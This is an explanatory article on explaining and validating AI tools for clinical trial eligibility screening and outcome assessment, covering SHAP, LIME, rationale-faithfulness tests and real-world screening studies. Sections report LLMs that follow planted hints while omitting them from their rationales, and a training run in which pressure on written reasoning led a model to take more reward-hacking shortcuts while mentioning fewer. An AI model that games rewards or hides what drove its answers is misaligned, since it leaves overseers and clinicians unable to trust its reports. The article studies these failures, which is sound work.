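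A different model could score 0.10 with neither input, 0.45 with the blood test, 0.35 with the phrase and 0.70 with both. In this model the two effects are simply added together, yet the Shapley values are also 0.35 and 0.25. The difference between the models matters for a patient who has the same blood result but whose doctor never wrote anything about stairs. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.40, she would be rejected under the first model, with a score of 0.30, and accepted under the second, with 0.45. Staff who had seen only the SHAP values could not have predicted these different outcomes. Some software reports interactions separately, but a model with 4,000 inputs has almost 8 million pairs of them.

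Most models need a value in every field, so to leave out a blood test, SHAP software substitutes results from the comparison patients. The credits therefore depend on whether those patients came from a heart clinic or from the general population, and the filled-in records may describe people who could not exist. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with every added input. Twenty inputs produce just over a million groups, so for many large models the software has to estimate the credits from a sample of them.

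### LIME builds a simple model around one patient

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain a model's score for one patient, LIME creates many altered versions of the patient's record, for example by deleting words or changing values, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions most like the original. The explanation is that formula, usually shown as a short list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score.

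The two-input model shows how much the weighting matters. The record has four possible versions: one with both inputs, two with a single input and one with neither. If all four count equally, a formula that adds up the inputs gives the blood test 0.35 and the phrase 0.25, as SHAP did. If each missing input cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the figures become 0.44 and 0.34. Both pairs describe the same model and the same patient, and a reader who sees only one pair cannot tell that the figures depend on the weighting.

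Real records have too many possible altered versions to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs can give different explanations. Altered notes may also be misleading, since deleting "no" from "no ankle swelling" leaves a symptom of heart failure.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that SHAP and LIME both show which inputs had the most influence, but not what association the model learned. A high score for "breathless on the stairs" doesn't show whether the model links breathlessness to heart failure or has merely learned that cardiologists write longer notes. For drug safety work, CIOMS says a company has to validate the explanation method as well as the model.

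### Counterfactuals find the smallest change that matters

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would change the output. The software takes the model, the record and the desired output, then searches for the nearest record that produces that output. For a rejected patient, the result might be "the tool would have accepted this patient if kidney function had been 30 instead of 28". Study staff can compare this with the protocol, and if the protocol accepts anyone with kidney function above 25, they have found an error.

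Counterfactuals also reveal the dependence that SHAP hid. If the cut-off is 0.50, the patient with both the blood test and the phrase scores 0.70 and qualifies, but would not qualify if either were missing. The counterfactual is faithful to the model for the changes tested, because the software ran the model on the changed record.

However, several changes are often equally small, and the software may show only one. It may suggest something impossible, such as making the patient ten years younger, unless its developers have ruled that out. In free text, what counts as a small change is unclear, since a single "not" can reverse a paragraph's meaning. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the patient's body, so raising the kidney result would not necessarily make the trial safer for her.

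### Heat maps mark regions of an image

A heat map is a copy of an image with colours over the regions that most influenced the model's score. In one method, software covers a small patch of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the image. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, or trace the score back through the network's later layers to broad regions of the image.

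Such a map shows which areas influenced the score but not what the model detected there. The breathless participant's X-ray might show both infection and fluid at the base of the right lung. A bright patch over that area would look the same whether the model had responded to the fluid, the infection or a wire from a heart monitor. The committee needs to know which it was, because fluid supports counting the admission and infection does not. Covering part of the X-ray with a grey square also produces an image unlike any the model was trained on, so the square itself may cause part of the fall in the score.

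### LLM rationales

An LLM given a patient's record and a question writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, one word or word fragment at a time. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. If the rationale comes first, as in chain-of-thought prompting, the model processes it as part of the input for the answer, so it may influence the result. It may also have no effect, because the record and the question are still in the input and may be enough to determine the answer without the written steps.

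A written rationale is easier to read than 4,000 SHAP values, and it can describe how facts fit together, which a list of individual scores cannot. But fluent writing is not evidence that the model's output depended on the stated reasons, so a sponsor has to test for that separately.

### Four tests of faithfulness

The most direct test is to delete the cited evidence. If the rationale cites fluid in the X-ray report, a tester removes that sentence and runs the model again. An unchanged answer suggests that the sentence wasn't needed, though the swollen legs and the diuretic may have been enough without it. The tester should also run the original record several times, because an LLM's answers to the same prompt typically vary. If the answer changes in 4% of those runs, a change in 10% of runs after deletions is weaker evidence that the deleted text mattered than the 10% alone would suggest.

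Changing one fact has the advantage of leaving a natural-looking record. The heart failure trial excludes people with severe kidney disease, so a tester might lower an eligible patient's recorded kidney function from 60 to 20. The tool should then reject the patient and give the kidney result as the reason. If it rejects the patient but cites their medicines, the rationale is unfaithful. If it still accepts the patient, the tester has found an error in the screening itself.

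In the hint test, the tester adds a hint to the input that should not count as evidence, such as a statement that a colleague thinks the patient is eligible. If the answer changes to match the hint but the rationale mentions only laboratory results, the rationale omits the reason for the change. This test is popular because it is easy to automate.

The last test randomises the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it learned in training. This erases that learning, so a faithful explanation should change beyond recognition. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied the test to heat maps and found that some methods produced much the same map as before, mostly tracing edges in the picture. A method that fails is not a reliable guide to what the model learned, but passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. The test also requires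 access to the weights, so a hospital cannot run it on a closed commercial LLM.

### Results from medical LLMs

Afolabi and colleagues ran deletion and hint tests on three commercial LLMs from 2025, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the deletion test, each model gave its answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again.

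Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This suggests that most of the quoted passages were not individually necessary, but the models may still have used them, since an exam question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting single steps sets only a lower limit on how much the reasoning mattered.

They put more weight on a second comparison, in which deletions turned wrong answers into right ones at a higher rate than they turned right answers into wrong ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. The evidence is thin because the models had initially answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and only ChatGPT's confidence interval excluded zero. Random variation could also explain part of the gap, because a model that usually gets 90% of questions right will tend to correct some of its mistakes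 on any second attempt.

In the hint test, the researchers added a line to the prompt naming one option as the correct answer. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Change in accuracy after one deletion | −2 points | −1 point | −5 points |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
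| Change in accuracy with a wrong hint | −65 points | −69 points | −74 points |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

It isn't surprising that a model trained to follow instructions follows a line that states the answer. It is more worrying that two of the models did not mention the hint, because someone reading their rationales would have found medical arguments for the wrong option and no sign that it came from the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it just as readily, so mentioning it did not make its answers more accurate. The automated search for mentions may have missed subtle ones.

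In another test, the team showed the three models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, although earlier research had found LLMs susceptible to this kind of pattern. Weaknesses evidently differ between models and tasks, and newer versions have since replaced these three models, so the figures may not hold for a tool that a hospital buys today.

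The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning. It notes that the study by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions, and it recommends extending the deletion method to free-text answers. Real research records are harder still because they are long, span several years and often contain contradictions.

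Yadav, Maughan and Subbian (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, studied a task much closer to cohort selection. They asked three open models to sort intensive-care patients into eight groups by the types and order of breathing support the patients had received. The models, DeepSeek-r1, Mistral Small and Phi-4, were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers read 100 responses from each model to look for faulty logic. One example was a statement that a patient had not been intubated and therefore belonged in the group for invasive ventilation, which requires intubation.

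They also checked 100 correct answers from each model for two signs of unfaithful reasoning, which were mistakes that the model silently corrected later and illogical jumps to the right answer. Both appeared in all three models, though faulty logic was generally more common. With the shortest prompt, which asked only for the final group, DeepSeek's reasoning contained faulty logic in 30 responses, silent corrections in 6 and unfaithful shortcuts in 5. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore miss wrong explanations that accompany correct classifications.

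Yadav and colleagues added a line to the prompt suggesting the wrong group and asked the model to report whether it had used the suggestion. Most prompts with added hints or examples lowered accuracy, but almost none moved answers towards the suggested group. The added text had disrupted the classification in some other way, and reading the responses did not reveal how.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tested two medical models that process images and text, and found that the result depends on how the tester plants the false claim. The tester can put the claim in a new message to the model, or insert it into the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. Inserting it into the reasoning had more influence in both models, but the difference was 39.8 percentage points in one and only 4.9 in the other. With that method, measured reliance on the claim was 73.5% and 61.6%.

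This is more favorable to rationales than the deletion results, because it indicates that what these models write in their reasoning often affects their answers. It also means that a mistake early in the reasoning can carry through to the answer. The two ways of planting a claim measure different things, so a vendor that quotes a single faithfulness score should say which method it used.

### When a rationale leaves something out

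Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an unfaithful rationale with an incomplete one. An LLM performs a huge number of small operations at once, so any short account of its computation has to omit most of them. A rationale could therefore leave out the hint and still report other things that affected the answer.

To test this, they planted hints in general-knowledge and science questions for three small open models. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others were hidden in the formatting, such as black squares beside the suggested option. At least 80% of the rationales were unfaithful by the usual standard, because the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

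They then tested the same rationales in other ways. Replacing the whole rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also retrained the models to forget individual reasoning steps, which in one model changed the answer for at least half of the rationales they could test. Many of the rationales that had failed the hint test therefore contained reasoning that affected the answer.

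Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model for many responses to the same question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omitting a hint doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful, but they don't claim that all rationales are faithful. The dispute has continued into late 2026 with papers such as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026).

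This distinction is of limited help in medical research, because a committee physician gets one rationale for each admission, not 16. If the name of the ward changed the classification but the rationale lists only true and relevant symptoms, the rationale is incomplete in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, and the physician still has no reason to suspect that the ward name had an influence. Their argument is more useful for choosing tests. A sponsor that tested with hints alone could reject a tool whose stated reasoning does influence its answers, so it should also check whether deleting or altering the reasoning changes those answers.

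A rationale can be useful to a reader even if it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help physicians judge whether a model's answer was correct. A physician can check an argument against the patient's record whether or not the model used it.

### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

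Developers might try to improve rationales by penalising bad ones during training, but Google published evidence in October 2026 that training on a model's written reasoning can backfire. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's language model, describes a small training run that was not used for any product. The run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and Google measured the effect on reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut without doing the task properly.

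*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

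The model therefore took more shortcuts and mentioned a smaller share of them, although it still mentioned most. The evidence comes from one small run, and the signs of shortcuts are an indirect measure of how often the model took them.

Still, a medical vendor could easily create the same pressure. Suppose trial staff rate a classification tool's rationales, and the vendor trains the tool on those ratings. Staff mark down every rationale that mentions the ward, because the ward shouldn't affect the classification. The tool may learn to ignore the ward, or only to stop mentioning it. The rationales would look better to staff in both cases. To find out which had happened, the vendor would have to change the ward's name in a set of records and count how often the classification changed.

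### What a correct quotation leaves unproved

An evidence-linked justification lets the reader check an answer against the record. Given the record and a question, the tool returns its answer with the exact passage or image region that supports it, preferably with the document's date and a link. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations with very little computation by checking that each quoted passage appears word for word in the record.

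CIOMS suggests that drug safety organisations may prefer such links to free-form reasoning, and that they require faithfulness tests before accepting an LLM's rationale as part of the audit trail, the record that lets an inspector reconstruct a decision. This is sensible, because a rationale in an audit trail looks like an account of why the decision was made. If nobody has tested it, an inspector could end up examining reasons that played no part in the decision. A link to the source implies only that the passage exists and that a person can judge whether it supports the answer.

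An accurate quotation doesn't show that the passage produced the output. When Afolabi and colleagues required exact quotations for every step, deleting the quoted text usually left the answer unchanged. An accurate quotation also doesn't show that the tool's interpretation of the passage is correct. "Treated for heart failure" may refer to an admission six years ago, to the patient's father, or to a diagnosis that a doctor copied from an old letter and nobody has confirmed since.

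The most serious gap is that an explanation can leave out contrary evidence elsewhere in the record. Suppose the tool counts the breathless participant's admission as heart failure and quotes the emergency doctor's note, "given furosemide for suspected fluid overload". The quotation is real and relevant, since furosemide is a diuretic. Two days later, however, another doctor wrote that a heart scan was unchanged, that the fluid on the X-ray was due to infection, and that she had stopped the furosemide. A physician who reads only the quoted line would probably agree with the tool, but might disagree after reading the whole record.

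A sponsor can reduce this risk by making the tool search separately for evidence against its answer and show both sets of passages. But the second search may miss evidence too, and the only way to measure how often is to have people read a sample of complete records.

Quotations are least helpful when an answer depends on something being absent. If a screening tool rejects a patient because her record contains no sign of current symptoms, it has no passage to quote. The tool can list the documents it searched and the terms it looked for, but a reviewer who wants to confirm the rejection has to read the notes.

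## Choosing who is in the study

AI screening tools reject most of the patients whose records they process, and staff rarely read the rejected records. Developers usually report how often a tool judges a single criterion correctly. Few studies count the eligible patients the tool missed, because experts would have to read every record to find them.

### How an LLM builds a shortlist

An LLM screening tool usually splits the protocol into separate criteria, retrieves the relevant parts of the patient's record, assesses whether the patient meets each criterion, combines the results and passes likely candidates to staff. In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025) describe such a tool from their company, Inato.

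The first step is necessary because trial registries publish the criteria as a block of free text. An LLM turns the block into a list, so "adults with symptomatic heart failure and no severe kidney disease" becomes separate questions about age, symptoms and kidney disease. It keeps nested conditions together, because splitting "a heart attack or a stroke" into two requirements would reject anyone who had experienced only one of them.

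Retrieval matters because records are long. The files in Inato's study averaged 28 pages, and a tenth of them had 73 pages or more. The software converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then picks the pages whose numbers best match the criterion. The LLM judges the criterion from those pages alone. If the note about breathlessness on the stairs is on another page, it cannot affect the answer, and the rationale won't mention it. On a benchmark with shorter records, Callies and colleagues found that the tool recognised more of the criteria that patients met when it received more pages, but no retrieval setting did as well as supplying every note.

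For each criterion, the LLM then answers that the patient is eligible, is not eligible, or has too little information in the record to tell. It also gives a rationale and quotations.

In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) set out a formal rule for combining the answers. A patient is eligible if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion, and is otherwise excluded. Small errors therefore accumulate, since a mistake on any one criterion is enough to reject an eligible patient. Callies and colleagues cite a median of 49 criteria for trials from 2016 to 2020. A tool that judged each of 49 criteria correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would accept only 37% of eligible patients. Real errors tend to cluster in poor records, so fewer eligible patients would be rejected overall, but most of those rejected would be patients with such records.

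Callies and colleagues tried replacing the strict rule with a count or percentage of failed criteria. No version they tried acceptably balanced missed patients against false alarms, so staff check the tool's answers and then decide whether to screen each patient further.

The strict rule also handles missing information unevenly. A patient whose record doesn't mention kidney disease, an exclusion criterion, stays in, while a patient whose record doesn't mention symptoms, an inclusion criterion, drops out. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes one remedy, a tool that emails the investigator when information is missing or unclear and reclassifies the patient based on the reply. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases.

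Another approach makes the combining step readable. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM translates the criteria into a formal program and extracts the evidence. Separate software then runs the program to reach the decision. A reviewer can check that last step exactly, as with a points score, but still has to trust or verify how the LLM interpreted the notes.

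### Coded definitions in studies of existing records

Researchers who study existing records often select patients using a coded definition. Suppose they want to follow people with heart failure after a new tablet goes on sale. They might include everyone who has the heart failure code I50 on two separate visits and a prescription for a diuretic, and exclude anyone with a code for severe kidney disease. Another hospital can apply the same definition, and critics can object to any criterion in it.

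The definition can match only what somebody coded. Loosening it brings in false cases, as the Manchester study found. In a trial, staff phone and examine each candidate, which removes most people who don't belong. A records study has no such step, so everyone who matches the definition is in the cohort and any false cases stay in the analysis.

An LLM can also extract the facts needed to apply a written definition. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* compared an LLM with hand-written rules for extracting facts from German memory clinic reports, to decide who could receive lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. Both passed their results to the same rule-based classifier. On 99 reports set aside for testing, the LLM version was right 94% of the time and the version with hand-written extraction rules 80%. The study concerned treatment, but researchers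 could select a cohort the same way and still be able to inspect the definition.

Some teams instead use an LLM to write the database query. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, warns that these systems can invent content or map a criterion to the wrong code. Such an error affects every patient at once, but a person who knows the codes can find it by reading one query.

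### Why a good rationale is weak reassurance

TrialGPT, an early LLM system from the US National Institutes of Health, starts with one patient and searches for suitable trials, the reverse of Inato's tool. In *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked three physicians to check its work on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. TrialGPT judged 87.3% of the pairs correctly, while the individual physicians scored between 88.7% and 90.0% against their own agreed answers. The physicians rated 87.8% of TrialGPT's explanations correct and 2.6% incorrect.

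The patients were synthetic and their descriptions averaged about 90 words, so TrialGPT did not have to search years of notes. It still missed about one in eight of the sentences that the physicians considered relevant. Its most common mistake was to answer "not enough information" when a doctor could have inferred the answer. The physicians assessed only whether the explanations were correct, although Jin and colleagues also call them faithful.

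Wornow and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, tested GPT-4 on real, de-identified notes from 86 patients with diabetes, using a 2018 competition benchmark with 13 criteria. It scored 0.93 on a measure that combines precision and recall, only slightly above the 0.91 of the competition's best entry, which used hand-written rules. Much of GPT-4's success depended on how people worded the criteria. Given the benchmark's own brief definitions, it recognised 74% of the criteria that patients met. This rose to 92% after the researchers studied sample patients and wrote more specific definitions.

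Two clinicians then compared 486 of GPT-4's rationales with the patients' records.

| GPT-4's decision | Rationale correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

The rationales were at least partly correct for 97% of the right decisions and 75% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only whether the rationale fits the record would therefore let three out of four wrong decisions through.

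Suppose a tool judges 1,000 criteria and gets 930 of them right. At Wornow and colleagues' rates, about 955 rationales would fit the record at least partly, and 53 of those would belong to wrong decisions. The error rate among these decisions would be 5.5%, only slightly lower than the overall rate of 7%. The other 45 or so rationales would contradict the record, and nearly 40% of those would belong to wrong decisions. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check the chart when a rationale contradicts the record, but a satisfactory rationale doesn't justify skipping that check.

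Wornow and colleagues interpret the 75% more favourably, suggesting that some of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong or that clinicians may reasonably disagree about whether a patient meets a criterion. This is plausible, because doctors can differ on what counts as advanced heart disease. But the clinicians also found clear errors, most often a drug or laboratory value that a later note had replaced.

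### From benchmarks to real patients

On the same 2018 benchmark, Inato's tool judged 93% of criteria correctly. It judged 87% correctly when it checked 485 real patients from 30 US research sites against 36 trials. The second result is less certain because the reference answers came from the tool's users. One person at each site confirmed or corrected the tool's output, so automation bias may have raised their agreement with it. When users had classified only the patient as a whole, the researchers inferred some of the answers for individual criteria.

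Most of the disagreement concerned reasons to exclude people. The reference answer almost always matched the tool's finding that an exclusion criterion did not apply, but matched its finding that one did apply only 59% of the time. Callies and colleagues suggest that staff were reluctant to rule a patient out without looking further. The staff may have been too cautious or the tool too strict, but in either case a hospital that reviews only accepted patients would never examine the tool's reasons for excluding others.

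By 2026 a few teams had counted missed patients directly. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to run on a small open model inside a Texas health centre. Reviewers checked all 149 test patients for eligibility for one trial, and the trial's principal investigator, who had treated them, settled disagreements. The tool found nine of the eleven eligible patients, a sensitivity of 82% (95% confidence interval 52% to 95%), and wrongly flagged three others.

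An ordinary screener did worse, finding only four eligible patients in a group of 55 that included all eleven. Syed and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and a tendency to exclude borderline cases. The comparison covers one screener's work for one trial, but it shows that manual screening can miss eligible patients too.

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, tested TrialGPT 2.0, which ranks trials by how well they suit the patient as well as by formal eligibility. In one part of the study, clinicians judged every combination of 100 cancer patients and nine trials. They strongly recommended 118 combinations, and the tool had found 103 of them (87%). For each combination, one of the three clinicians whose judgments set the reference answer had seen the tool's output, which may have raised the agreement between the tool and the clinicians.

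The tool missed more in live use. For 27 cases at a hospital in Chicago, the tool and the staff searched for trials separately, and a panel of specialists chose from the combined list. The panel made 54 recommendations. The tool alone found 37 of these, staff alone found nine, and both found eight. The tool added a lot, but it found only eight of the 17 that staff found. The number of suitable trials that both searches missed is unknown.

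In three cases, staff had suggested every trial that the panel chose. In one of them, TrialGPT 2.0 ruled the patient out of a trial for people without earlier treatment because the record listed chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the patient's lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumour was effectively untreated. An exact quotation from the record about the chemotherapy would have been accurate but would have supported the wrong decision.

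Results also vary between protocols. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, ChatGPT-4.0 screened 124 breast cancer cases, and its sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* reports sensitivities between 83% and 92% for three LLMs, which disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria. A sponsor therefore can't assume that a tool that worked in one trial will work in the next.

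High average accuracy can hide missed matches. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that AI tools assess eligibility criteria with 93% accuracy but only 80% sensitivity, which means they miss about one in five true matches. Some tools have not yet processed a real patient record. *TrialJev* (2026), for example, was trained and evaluated on synthetic patient descriptions, and its developers say nobody should use it for enrolment.

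There is no consistent evidence that AI saves staff time. In the study by Fang and colleagues, clinicians took 58 seconds per patient with the tool and 130 without it, excluding time spent reading about the patient. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised comparison on hundreds of real records in which AI did not significantly shorten chart review. People working with AI were the most accurate. AI alone was less accurate than people alone, the reverse of the Texas result. Inato claims an 80% saving, but it compared its users with a published estimate from 2012, not with the same staff working by hand.

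### What the RECTIFIER trial measured

Most of these studies end before anyone joins a trial, but the Boston experiment with RECTIFIER, published in JAMA in 2025, also counted enrolments. *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the size of each group.

| | RECTIFIER with staff review | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
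| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was the time until a patient was found eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that at any given moment patients in the AI group were reaching that point at nearly twice the rate. Few patients enrolled, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two enrolment rates runs from 1.05 to 3.2, so the true gain could be slight or very large.

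The people who phoned patients did not know which method had selected each one, so they could not favour either group. In each group, about 7% of eligible patients enrolled, which suggests that the extra enrolments came from finding more candidates rather than more willing ones.

Because patients were randomly assigned, both groups should have contained about the same share of eligible patients. If the 20.4% is right, staff working alone missed about 170 eligible patients by the end of the study. They may have rejected some and not reached others, since both groups had a fixed period for screening. The comparison doesn't show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER missed. The table would look the same if the true share was 25%, in which case the tool and its reviewers missed about 100 people.

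Staff reviewed the charts that RECTIFIER accepted, but Mass General Brigham describes no check of the charts the tool rejected, so the results don't include its sensitivity. Anyone the initial database query missed was in neither group.

Explanations seem to have played little part in the tool's success. Ghosh and colleagues note that in an earlier test on past records, the LLM behind RECTIFIER answered only yes or no on each criterion. It was still more accurate overall than trained staff, at 92.7% against 89.1%. Staff can check an unexplained yes by reading the patient's chart, but they would need some other reason to open the chart after an unexplained no.

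### The 50 patients nobody sees

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 records for the heart failure trial, and 500 of the patients are eligible. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Staff read the 925 flagged charts and remove the 475 false alarms. They can calculate the tool's positive predictive value (49%) from this review, but not its sensitivity, because they never see the 50 patients it missed. The only errors they see are false alarms, so they may ask the vendor to make the tool stricter, which would probably make it miss more patients.

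The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged charts. But only one in about 180 of them belongs to an eligible patient, so a sample of 200 contains 1.1 on average. The chance of finding none at all is

(1 − 50/9,075)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A clean sample would therefore be weak evidence. With no misses among 200 charts, the 95% upper limit is about 1.5%, or 135 missed patients in the whole pile. The tool's sensitivity could then be as low as 77%.

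Staff would have to read about 530 charts to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At 20 minutes each, Syed and colleagues' estimate for manual review, this would take 177 hours, compared with 67 hours for 200 charts. A hospital running one small trial may decide it can't afford this, but a vendor selling the same tool to 50 hospitals could spread the cost.

Staff make better use of their hours if they sample more heavily from the unflagged records with high scores. Both patients whom the Texas tool missed had scored about 1.7, against a cut-off of 2. If 30 of the 50 missed patients are among the 500 unflagged records with the highest scores, a sample of 200 from those 500 will contain about 12 missed patients. Staff still need to sample the low scores, because a patient whose symptoms nobody wrote down may score close to zero. They also have to weight the results, or the heavily sampled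 group will distort the estimate.

### When the missed patients have something in common

Losing 50 patients at random would slow recruitment a little and leave the trial's result much the same. Selection bias arises when a person's chance of entering a study is related to something that also affects the result. Suppose 400 of the 500 eligible patients attend the main hospital and 100 attend outlying clinics that send scanned letters. The tool finds 380 of the hospital patients (95%) and 70 of the clinic patients (70%). Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but clinic patients make up under 16% of the candidates it finds, compared with 20% of all eligible patients.

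Several kinds of error could produce such a gap:

- **Language.** Developers have built and tested matching systems mainly on English records, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. The clinicians who checked GPT-4's rationales also found mistakes about which language a patient spoke, and speaking English was one of the benchmark's criteria.
- **Site.** In a sample of 1,000 pages from Inato's research sites, 46% contained tables, images, graphs or handwriting, which software that processes only text can garble or lose.
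- **Quality of records.** CancerNetwork attributes 28% of the errors in one cancer matching system to missing structured data, which often caused the system to miss patients when a record only implied that they met a criterion.

In a randomised trial, these misses happen before anyone is assigned to the tablet or the placebo. They affect both arms equally, so the comparison remains fair, but the result may not apply to the clinics' patients. If the tablet works less well in people who live far from a hospital, the trial will overstate its average benefit.

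Studies of existing records lack the protection of random assignment. Suppose researchers compare 2,000 heart failure patients who took the tablet with 2,000 who didn't, and the tablet has no effect on survival. In each group, 600 patients have severe disease, of whom 20% die, and 1,400 have mild disease, of whom 5% die. Everyone on the tablet attends a heart clinic that writes detailed notes, so the tool finds 90% of them. Among patients not on the tablet, it finds 90% of those with severe disease, because they are often in hospital, but only half of those with mild disease, because their notes are short.

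| | Took the tablet | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Mild cases found | 1,260 of 1,400 | 700 of 1,400 |
| Deaths among those found | 171 of 1,800 (9.5%) | 143 of 1,240 (11.5%) |

The useless tablet appears to reduce deaths by about 18%. Every patient in the cohort has heart failure, so checking the included records would not reveal the problem. Researchers could correct for severity if they had measured it well, but sparse notes make that hard. A coded definition can cause the same bias if doctors code mild disease less often, but a critic can read the definition and predict who will be missing.

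There is little evidence on whether real tools miss some groups more than others. Ghosh and colleagues describe the measurement of bias in this field as "limited to non-existent". Winship Cancer Institute states that prescreening errors tend to affect underrepresented patients more, as their records may be scattered across several health systems, but it gives no figures. Fang and colleagues address bias by using a model without task-specific training and testing it at varied sites. Neither step shows whether the tool misses more patients in one group than in another.

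In Boston, Mass General Brigham compared the race, gender and ethnicity of patients who enrolled through RECTIFIER and through manual screening, and found no significant differences. This is mildly reassuring at best, because only 54 people enrolled. If a minority group had made up 7 of the 35 patients who enrolled through RECTIFIER (20%) and 1 of the 19 who enrolled through manual screening (5%), the difference would not have been statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone whom both methods rejected.

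A hospital could look for a gap by sampling the unflagged charts of the group it is worried about. If the outlying clinics account for 1,500 of the 9,075 unflagged records and 30 of the 50 misses, a random 200 of those 1,500 will contain about four missed patients. The chance of finding none is about 1%, compared with about 33% if staff draw 200 charts from all 9,075.

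## Extracting study outcomes from records and images

The experts who judge study outcomes often disagree with one another, so researchers test whether a tool disagrees with experts more than they disagree among themselves, rather than expecting perfect agreement. A tool can pass this test and still distort a trial's results if it misses more events in one treatment group than in the other.

### How people decide outcomes, and how often they disagree

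In studies of existing records, trained abstractors read charts and enter the outcomes on a form. In trials that rely on images, central readers, such as pathologists who don't treat the participants, score every slide or scan. For heart attacks, strokes and admissions, a clinical events committee usually reviews a file from the hospital. Its members are normally blinded, meaning they don't know which treatment the participant received.

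Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, describe how central adjudication worked in seven trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis. Two experts independently judged each reported event against the trial's definition. The committee discussed any disagreement, and its chair broke ties. Some trials also require a written explanation. Under the protocol in *Rationale and design of 'discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults'*, when two reviewers disagree, one explains their choice in detail and the other considers the explanation. If they still disagree, a third reviewer decides without seeing their answers.

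Researchers often report agreement as kappa (κ), which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the influenza vaccine trial that Cunningham and colleagues used for their test, committee reviewers agreed with each other on 94% of hospital admissions. The committee counted about 26% of admissions as heart failure, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²). That gives a kappa of about 0.84, close to the 0.85 the researchers report.

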